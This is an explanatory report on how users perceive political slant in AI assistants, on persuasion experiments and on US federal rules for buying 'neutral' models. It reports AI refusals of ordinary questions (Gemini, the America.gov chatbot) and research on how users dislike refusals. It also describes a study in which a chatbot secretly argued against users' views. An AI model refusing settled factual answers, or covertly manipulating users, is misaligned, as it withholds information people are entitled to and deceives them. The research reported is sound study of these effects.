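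Liberals and conservatives gave Grok nearly equal scores on average because large differences on individual issues cancelled out. Liberals liked its replies better on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them better on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Grok also had the lowest approval of any model among liberals, so its near-equal scores mean that both sides were lukewarm. One reader praised it for answering immediately and without sugar-coating, but a model that does this will annoy whichever side it disagrees with.

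The result on transgender athletes is one of the few that separate a gender topic from other issues. The 2025 study also included transgender rights among its 30 topics, but its headline results combine them with subjects as different as tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. The swings in Grok's scores across topics show why an overall average is a poor guide to how a model handles gender. Other models varied too. On school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the models' ordinary replies were more popular with conservatives.

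Asking readers which party a reply favours can give a different result from asking whether they approve of it. A refusal favours neither party, so readers could rate it as having no slant and still strongly dislike it. Party is also only a rough guide to people's views on a particular issue. Stray and colleagues analysed which opinions go together and found that views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general divide between liberals and conservatives. A reader asked which party an answer on the death penalty favours is therefore partly guessing what each party's voters believe.

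In the 2026 study, readers approved less of replies to emotionally or politically charged questions, especially the models' ordinary replies. OpenAI's automated test also found more bias in replies to charged prompts. The 2025 study started with neutrally worded questions, and Hall leaves leading questions and personalised answers for later work. Its scores could therefore understate the slant people see when they ask angry questions about politics.

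### Is the slant in the answer or in the reader?

People with strong views tend to think news coverage is unfair to their side, even when both sides see the same report. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In the best-known experiment, published by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in 1985, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. The pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students thought 16% were favourable and 57% unfavourable. The effect is often stronger in people who know more about the subject.

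This effect alone doesn't explain how readers see AI answers, because it would make Republicans see a left lean and Democrats see a right lean in the same text. In 2025, Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. In the later round, Democrats still saw a left lean in three of five major models.

But party did affect how much slant people saw. Suppose Republicans give a model −0.25 and Democrats give it −0.09 (these figures are invented). The midpoint, −0.17, represents the lean that the two groups agree on, and each group's distance from it, 0.08, represents the effect of party. In the actual results, both parties likewise saw a lean, and their disagreement about its size was smaller than the lean itself. The scores alone can't show whether Republicans are exaggerating the lean because of the hostile media effect or Democrats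 are overlooking a lean that matches their own views.

Agreement between the parties also doesn't prove that the lean is in the text. Americans had heard for years that chatbots were "woke", and people from both parties may have looked for a left lean because they expected one. Removing the models' names prevents readers from applying what they have heard about Grok or ChatGPT, but not what they have heard about AI in general. Researchers could check this by showing some readers the same answers labelled as the work of a human writer. Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, studied the related question of how readers' sense of bias changes when a language model edits or writes a news article, and found that people's judgements differ from automatic ones.

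The two-paragraph replies in the study by Stray and colleagues come closest to testing the hostile media effect on AI answers. Both sides read the same text, which gave each side equal space. Readers rated these replies almost as fair as replies that argued only for their own side, with an average difference of at most 2%. A strong hostile media effect would have led both sides to call the balanced replies unfair. Readers also gave very low overall ratings less often to the balanced replies (4%) than to the models' ordinary ones (7%).

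On some issues, users approved less of a balanced reply than of one that took their side. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply on abortion, and liberals' approval was 14% lower for the one on police funding. One reader rejected a balanced reply about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

The study wasn't designed to test the effect, though. It recruited a broad sample of Americans, many of whom had mild or mixed views, while the students in 1985 cared intensely about the conflict they were watching. A proper test would recruit activists from both sides of one issue, show them the same reply and ask which side it favoured.

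### What the neutrality prompt changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried to reduce the slant by adding a short instruction asking the models to take a neutral stance. People who judged the new answers in the same way saw significantly less of a left lean. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the change was clearest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models in the future.

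The new answers used words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides" more often. On the death penalty, a Google model with the instruction gave strong arguments for each position and concluded that "There is no widespread consensus on this issue". Readers also thought the neutral answers were higher quality.

The instruction could have worked by adding the other side's arguments, or just by adding cautious phrases that readers associate with neutrality. The difference matters because an answer can include a phrase like "this issue is complex" and still give only one side's case. Researchers could test this by adding the cautious phrases to one copy of a one-sided answer and the missing arguments to another, then having people judge both. The 2026 study suggests that the arguments have some effect, since its balanced replies consisted almost entirely of two opposing paragraphs.

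Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted, ahead of answers that leaned their own way. He concludes that Americans don't want an AI that echoes their politics. The 2026 results partly contradict this. Replies written from the reader's own side had the highest approval, at about 0.75, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 for balanced replies.

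One explanation is that people tend to call an answer unslanted when they agree with it. Hall's unslanted group would then include many answers that readers liked for confirming their views. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding which side each reply took before anyone read it. Even so, balance reduced approval by less than 10% on average. This supports a weaker version of Hall's conclusion, that most people will accept an answer that also gives the other side's case.

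Models that can write a more neutral answer on request are still bad at predicting how slanted an answer will look to readers. Grimmer said that the models "can't assess bias in the same way that our respondents could". *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports a similar problem in journalism: edits by language models made partisans more receptive to news across party lines, but the models overestimated how well their edits worked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated tests could therefore show steady improvement while readers notice little difference.

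Hall therefore wants companies to ask users whether answers seem slanted. He concedes that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly, and suggests surveying small groups and training a model to predict their ratings. That could work for a while, but the model would need new human ratings as politics changed, and a company could end up training its assistant to improve the predicted ratings rather than users' actual ones.

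### When an accurate answer looks slanted

Hagendorff argues that accuracy can look like a left lean. This could also apply to readers' judgements, since a reader may call an answer slanted because it reports an unwelcome fact.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think this explains their results. Their questions were mostly about trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and Democrats and independents, as well as Republicans, saw a slant on many topics. The argument is convincing for the death penalty but weaker for tariffs or the minimum wage, where an answer usually includes claims about prices and jobs. An economist and a voter could disagree about whether a sentence on the cost of tariffs is a fact or an argument against the president's policy.

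The researchers warn that companies should use perceived slant as only one of several measures. Hall told Harrison that users may see incorrect answers as neutral and correct ones as slanted. He thinks that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh readers' perceptions. The team planned to test questions with clear factual answers next, and Hall suspected that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might strike people as biased.

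His example of neutrality going wrong comes from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini left it to each person to decide. Survey respondents asked only which party the reply favoured might well have rated it neutral.

Tone can make an answer look biased even when the substance is defensible. One reader in the 2026 study objected to Claude's reply on birthright citizenship because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Claude could have given the same information without judging that view by explaining that most courts and legal scholars read the Constitution the other way.

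### OpenAI's response

OpenAI didn't dispute the scores when Fox Business asked about them. A spokesperson said ChatGPT is meant to help people learn and explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints". The company said that users can customise ChatGPT, so their experiences may differ, and that under its Model Spec, the model should assume an objective point of view.

The researchers replied that they were measuring how the models' default answers look to users, not what the companies intend. They accepted that companies are trying to be neutral, but said "the models look left-slanted to users by default". OpenAI's reply about customisation doesn't address this, because many people never change the settings. The Model Spec doesn't address it either, because it only sets out the company's aims.

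The researchers also criticised the way companies collect feedback. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user objected to the politics of an answer, its length or a mistake in it. A company that trains its assistant on what each user likes could also give people answers that match their existing views. The researchers would prefer companies to ask users directly whether an answer is slanted.

### Do people notice in everyday use?

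Respondents in these studies were looking for bias because the researchers had asked them about it. The 2025 study also showed two answers side by side, which makes an omission much easier to spot. Someone using ChatGPT at home sees one answer and usually isn't thinking about bias.

Interviews from October 2025 suggest that many users aren't worried about political slant. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation, a research organisation, found that the chatbot users it interviewed generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media, and that few knew much about how either worked. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that accuses chatbots of consistent left-wing bias, quotes these findings as a sign that users don't recognise the slant in chatbots' answers.

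The interviews fit a less alarming reading equally well. People may report little slant in everyday use because they come across little of it. Most people rarely ask an assistant about politics, and when they do, the answer usually covers more than one side. Aldahoul and colleagues examined a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and found that about four in five replies to political questions were neutral.

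All of these readers were American, so their judgements, like the comparisons with American voters, depend on what counts as the centre in American politics. Stray and colleagues designed their method to work without a left–right scale, so that researchers elsewhere could define the two sides of an issue for their own country and ask people there.

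## Does perceived bias reduce trust and use?

When people read that an assistant is biased against their party, they become harder to persuade. They also report slightly less trust in AI and less interest in using it. Whether they actually use it less is still unknown.

Claims that bias reduces trust can refer to four different outcomes. Stated trust is what people say in surveys about an assistant's reliability or intentions. Willingness to use is whether they expect to use it. Persuasion is how far their opinions move after a conversation with it, and actual use is how they use it outside paid studies. Someone could call ChatGPT biased in a survey but still accept its argument about rent control and keep using it for tasks such as planning a holiday.

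### A warning about the other party

In the most direct experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject. The claims included that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Of the first 2,414 people asked, 93% believed at least one of the six claims.

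In the final sample, 2,144 people each discussed one of their own mistaken beliefs with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four randomly assigned screens.

| Screen before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
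|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | |
| General notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral | About 1.17 | About 2%, within chance |
| Lighter warning that the training text favours the other party's side | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavier warning that adds the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The heavier warning added real facts and photographs. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The heavier warning had little more effect than the lighter one.

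The margin of error on the 28% figure runs from 16% to 40%. The warning also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it when they saw no message, compared with 22% after the heavier warning. Even so, almost three-quarters of the average persuasive effect remained after an explicit claim that the assistant was on the other side.

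The researchers found no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. The wording also differed slightly between the two groups. The lighter warning assured Republicans that these systems "are designed to be neutral", but Democrats saw no such assurance, according to the full texts in DiGiuseppe and Robison's February preprint.

To find out how the warnings worked, the researchers had a second model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person had argued more and, in a separate run, which had been more dismissive. People who saw the heavier warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of disengaging or dismissing the assistant, although the measure of dismissiveness was less reliable.

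The heavier warning reduced trust less than it reduced persuasion. People's trust in chatbots to give reliable information fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who saw no message only about 53% of the time. Willingness to use ChatGPT again fell by 0.20 standard deviations, but the question was only about using it to challenge one's opinions on economic and political issues, so someone could answer "extremely unlikely" and still use it every day for work.

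The groups received different messages, but the model's instructions stayed the same, so the study partly separates the effect of an assistant's reputation from the effect of what it says. The separation is imperfect because the model responds to what people write, so those who argued more will have received different replies. The warnings could have made people discount the same arguments, or could have changed the conversation in ways that led to weaker ones.

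In this experiment the assistant argued for the expert consensus, so the warnings left people with more mistaken beliefs than they would otherwise have had. An accusation of bias could have this effect even if it were unfair. But participants read the warning immediately before a single short chat, and the effect might fade among people who use ChatGPT every day.

### A Chinese label and a warning about manipulation

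An experiment published in July 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that always argued against their position. The topic was either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Half the participants read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and the other half read that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese company. Both were really GPT-4o.

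Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot's origin label made no detectable difference. People who thought they were debating a Chinese model made concessions about as often as the others. Only 10 of participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin.

Before the conversation, the "Chinese" label lowered people's trust in the model's good intentions and integrity by 0.26 standard deviations, but did not change their trust in its competence. People can therefore distrust an assistant's motives and still accept its arguments.

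Liu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from DiGiuseppe and Robison's because Americans find a foreign rival more distant than the opposing party at home. A simpler possible explanation is that the label never made participants see a bias. The description of ZhengheAI didn't accuse it of anything and even called it state-of-the-art, and after the debate, participants' ratings of its objectivity weren't detectably lower than those for DiscoveryAI. Another is that China has no obvious stake in whether social media makes Americans stupid.

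The study was also small. Its main test could rule out only differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations, and the heavier warning about ChatGPT had an effect of about 0.22, so the test could have missed a similar negative effect from the Chinese label. Liu and colleagues also calculate that their data favour "no difference" by about 12 to one, but that ratio depends on how large an effect one expected beforehand.

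A warning can make AI less persuasive without mentioning a party or a country. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may stress one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning roughly halved how much conversations with a model changed people's political attitudes. The reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations hadn't moved people far. In the second experiment, also telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference.

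The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment didn't mention a party either, but it had almost no effect. It was mostly reassuring, describing diverse training data and companies' efforts to reduce bias. A notice's effect seems to depend on whether people suspect that the assistant has a motive. A claim about party bias can raise that suspicion, and a claim about manipulation may do so at least as well.

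Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not a significant drop. People apparently became warier of the conversation without changing their opinion of the technology. The researchers' warning was also accurate, because the models in the study were trying to persuade.

### When users don't notice the slant

All these experiments drew attention to the source, but a company that wanted to influence its users would presumably not tell them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot, with web search and other features of commercial products, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view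 of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the proposal, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

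One reason is that the chatbot seldom mentioned basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate. More exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further.

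The hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, by 0.12 standard deviations. They reported no less trust in it than the control group and sent about as many messages, but they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 standard deviations each. The message counts are weak evidence about how much people would ordinarily use it, because the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

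People can also recognise bias and still be swayed by it. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about autumn, yet it shifted their opinions about ten times as much as the hidden arguments did.

In a smaller experiment during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A subtle slant therefore seems to have more influence when the whole conversation is about the subject.

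Such conversations are a small share of use. On the researchers' platform, 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. By the same estimate, about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, which could still be a lot of people on a popular assistant.

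Much of the concern about unintended influence comes from an experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign, when Biden was still the Democratic candidate. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered voters discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. All three models favoured Biden, though nobody had instructed them to persuade. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4.

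In the better-known result, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That measure exaggerates the change in people's views because it counts anyone above 50 points as a full vote for Biden, even someone who only moved from 50 to 51. Participants who talked to a model ended up giving Biden about 1.5 to 2.3 more points, depending on the model, than 240 people who only wrote down their thoughts.

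People who were more excited than concerned about AI shifted by 2.6 points, while those who distrusted it shifted by 1.0. Of the 58 Trump supporters who became less supportive of him, only two came to see AI less favourably. Among Trump supporters who kept or increased their support, 32 reported a lower opinion of AI. One said the experience showed how poor current models were at "hiding their biases". These comparisons can't show whether disliking AI made people harder to persuade or whether disagreeing with it made them dislike it.

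Potter and colleagues couldn't identify which feature of the conversations caused the shift, and some participants clearly noticed the slant. A similar experiment, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them that the model might be biased. Potter and colleagues report that the partisan models shifted people's decisions toward the models' own leanings. But that experiment's researchers had deliberately made those models strongly partisan, and the topics were unfamiliar, so people had few settled views on them.

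The newer evidence on ordinary assistants is more reassuring. Aldahoul and colleagues likewise found no detectable effect from models that leaned left or right on a topic but were not instructed to argue. The 2024 result remains hard to explain, also because people knew Biden and Trump far better than most policies, which should have made their opinions harder to change. The older models may have favoured one side more openly.

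### Refusals, balanced answers and opinions

Users dislike refusals, so making an assistant refuse political questions to avoid accusations of bias could leave them less satisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people saw a series of 18 exchanges that mixed correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

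Giving a reason made an occasional refusal more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent. Occasional refusals also didn't lead people to consider the assistant's other answers more accurate. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), explained refusals likewise did better than unexplained ones but worse than full answers.

Nahar and colleagues left out political questions, and the refusals they tested gave missing or conflicting information as the reason. A political refusal could be worse for trust if users suspect that someone on the other side would have gotten an answer. It could also be better, because some people think chatbots shouldn't discuss politics at all. An experiment could test this by giving people a refusal, a balanced answer or a one-sided answer to the same question about abortion, then measuring their trust.

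Users have responded better to balanced answers. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three chatbots in a study of about 80 people. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Users clearly trusted the opposing chatbot least, but the gap between the other two could be due to chance. This fits the finding by Stray and colleagues that most people accept a balanced reply, though that study measured approval of an answer, not trust in the assistant. It also fits Republicans' greater interest in using models instructed to be neutral.

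Disagreement can also reduce trust when it comes from an assistant that is supposed to be on the user's side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that identified with a party. Trust in AI was lower when a chatbot from the person's own party disagreed with them than when it agreed. Trust was also lower after a chatbot from the other party agreed with them. The study found that these surprising conversations reduced political hostility more than the conversations people trusted most. The trust result was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned the test in advance.

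High trust isn't always a good sign. Most of the people interviewed for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) thought a voting-advice chatbot compared the parties fairly, and most trusted it to some degree. They had accepted its recommendations without question until the interviewer reminded them it could be wrong. An assistant can be balanced and still misstate a party's policy. The lower ratings from women and from non-binary and trans participants in Gaba and colleagues' interviews suggest that bias on other grounds may also affect trust.

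### Choosing an assistant by its politics

Americans choose AI systems partly by politics when an experiment offers them a choice. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 points in a later one, even though the experimenters were paying people for accurate answers in the later task.

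Overall, 71% of participants returned to a system they had already preferred. The figures imply a rate of about 77% when people could see the brand names and 65% when they couldn't. Reputation therefore seems to strengthen loyalty, but people also recognise something they like in the answers. That could be political agreement or just a clearer style.

Choosing from four systems in an experiment is easier than changing assistants in daily life, where price, habit and an employer's software also matter. At least one organised campaign, QuitGPT, has called for a political boycott of ChatGPT, urging people to cancel their subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison link the campaign to political donations by AI companies and their executives. If that link is right, balanced answers wouldn't satisfy the people leaving. Subscription records could show how many users have left and whether they came back,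 but the companies hold them.

Törnberg and colleagues worry that if users sort themselves by party, assistants could become more partisan, because companies train models on feedback from their own users. They tested this by training pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one model on an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other on an audience that was 90% Republican. Afterwards, the paired models chose different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model. In a smaller test, models trained on separate audiences gave different answers to 32% of questions, and using feedback drawn from the whole population reduced that to 4%.

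The simulated audiences were far more one-sided than a real assistant's audience is likely to be. The process would reinforce itself only if users noticed the resulting differences and switched assistants because of them, and the researchers haven't shown that they would.

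## What do governments require of assistants on political topics?

The US federal government has no general rule about what an assistant may tell the public about politics, but since July 2025 it has required the models it buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. China sets political limits for every assistant that companies offer to its public. The European Union regulates risk and disclosure, but mostly not viewpoints.

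The American rule has had little visible effect. Agencies spent much of 2026 writing contract language, and no agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract because of a model's political slant.

### What Trump ordered

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agency heads to buy only large language models developed in line with two principles.

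The first is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, science and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. A model must not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

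Trump defines DEI broadly, to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. His definition also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. He doesn't define these concepts or explain what counts as incorporating one.

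Trump gives three examples of distorted output. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. A third advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump names no company, but all three examples match complaints about Google's Gemini from February 2024, almost a year and a half earlier. Only the first is clearly a factual error, while the second is unequal treatment and the third is a bad moral judgment.

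The order applies only to federal purchasing. Trump writes that the government should be reluctant to regulate how commercial AI models work, so OpenAI still decides what ChatGPT tells ordinary users.

### What vendors have to document

The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to write guidance within 120 days, but OMB took 141. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB memorandum M-26-04, 2025) repeats both principles almost word for word but drops the phrase "such as DEI".

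Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this, so a company could meet the minimum without changing how its model answers.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, descriptions of content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and details of any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. OMB is especially interested in the system prompt's instructions for responding when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Officials could therefore check instructions that outside researchers usually can't see, although the memorandum doesn't require them to publish what they find. Where practicable, agencies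 should not demand model weights (the numbers that training produces) or other sensitive technical data.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited, because it bans no particular model and is mainly about getting information. That is a fair description of the buying stage, but the contract terms are tougher. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government seek triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment.

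Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. New contracts must include the terms. Agencies must also add them to existing contracts before extending them, but only "to the extent practicable". The memorandum exempts national security systems and models that contractors use incidentally. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### What agencies have done since

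The Department of Energy issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on 8 May 2026, eight weeks after the deadline. Its additions to OMB's minimum include bias tests before an AI system goes into use and a plan for fixing any bias. The instructions don't cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. They also use "bias" in an older sense, as systematic unfairness that conflicts with the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. Vendors have to satisfy both this definition and Trump's.

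The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo describes compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory and includes template contract language that each part of the department may adapt to the risk of a purchase.

The most contested text came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use. It rewrote its clause twice in seven months.

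| Text | Names DEI as a dogma | What the vendor must do about ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Yes | Supply a neutral model and disclose any built-in judgments |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | No | The same |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Ensure neutrality |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No | No general duty of neutrality, but the government may test for ideological content |

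The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the order. It banned intentional ideological judgments even if the vendor disclosed them. It also banned models from refusing requests on the basis of their developers' discretionary policies. That ban could have overridden, for example, Anthropic's rule against writing political propaganda. The June draft removed the ban on refusals but made the neutrality duty absolute (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

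Contractors objected that they couldn't promise neutrality, especially when they resell someone else's model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition saying its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

GSA largely gave in on the final clause, which took effect on 19 October. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to have their model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the vendor's removal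 costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause applies to chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, and that formal rulemaking will follow. On its face, the clause falls short of Trump's order, under which contracts must require compliance with both principles. An agency that buys through GSA may have to add its own terms on neutrality.

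### Has anyone lost a contract?

Grok is the obvious test case. A coalition of civil society groups complained to OMB that buying or using Grok violates the order, citing its "white genocide" posts and its statements doubting the Holocaust death toll. Hickok (2026), whose organisation belongs to the coalition, wrote in March in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

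Grok's worst posts came from the public version on X, and xAI may have configured the government's version differently. Agencies therefore have a reason to test the government's version, but none has published results from such a test.

Hickok also points out that the rules barely affect existing contracts. For example, xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025, so the government may not have to add the new terms until it considers an extension in early 2027. She also objects that vendors supply their own bias scores. GSA's right to run its own tests would partly address this objection, but only if GSA uses it.

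Her complaint that users can report bad outputs only to the vendor is too strong, since OMB also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report them. Her claim that language models have no mechanism for determining facts is also too strong, because a model with web search can check claims. In the British persuasion experiment, such a model's accuracy ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

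In early 2026, Anthropic insisted on safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded by banning the company's products across the government, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) describes no complaint about Claude's political answers, so the ban is not evidence that anyone has enforced the order.

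The government's own chatbot on America.gov stopped answering a question about fraud in the 2020 election. Whatever the reason, refusing to state a settled fact is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking.

### Is naming DEI compatible with neutrality?

The administration has a reasonable case for a purchasing rule. The government needs accurate tools, and a department that uses an assistant to summarise research shouldn't have to guess which findings the developer has softened. Gemini's false historical images did come from a rule about diversity, and most outside tests find that models lean left when they have to choose a side. Trump's order is also milder than its title suggests. It told OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and let vendors comply through disclosure.

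Naming DEI is harder to defend, because Trump lists only concepts that conservatives criticise. If a later president replaced "DEI" with "Christian nationalism", conservatives would see the sentence as partisan. Naming DEI also adds little to the rule, since a ban on distorting answers for any ideology would already cover Gemini's images. OMB's version doesn't mention DEI and works just as well.

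The list can also conflict with the order's own requirement of truthfulness, for example when a federal employee asks whether American employers discriminate by race. "Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers", published in 2022, describes an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by about two percentage points, and a minority of companies accounted for much of the gap.

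An accurate assistant has to report that result, but it can do so without endorsing a theory of systemic racism, and it can add that people disagree about what to call the pattern. This answer complies with both principles if "incorporation" means treating a contested theory as an unstated premise. But if the word means any use of the concept, the assistant would have to suppress factual information about race, and Trump's definition of DEI includes such suppression.

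"Transgenderism" is a harder case of the same problem. Many trans people reject the word because it makes being trans sound like a belief system. In January 2025 Trump had already ordered agencies to define "woman" and "man" by biological sex. An assistant that explains both definitions of "woman" would follow OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. But an official who takes the January order as the neutral position could call one of those definitions a dogma, and the text leaves unclear who would be right.

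The order also does little to address the slant that researchers measure. It forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding judgments, but most of the evidence suggests that the left lean comes from training text and example replies that nobody chose for their politics. A company could honestly deny intentionally encoding anything and still sell a model that leans left. The general requirement that a model be "neutral" might cover this, but the order provides no way to measure neutrality.

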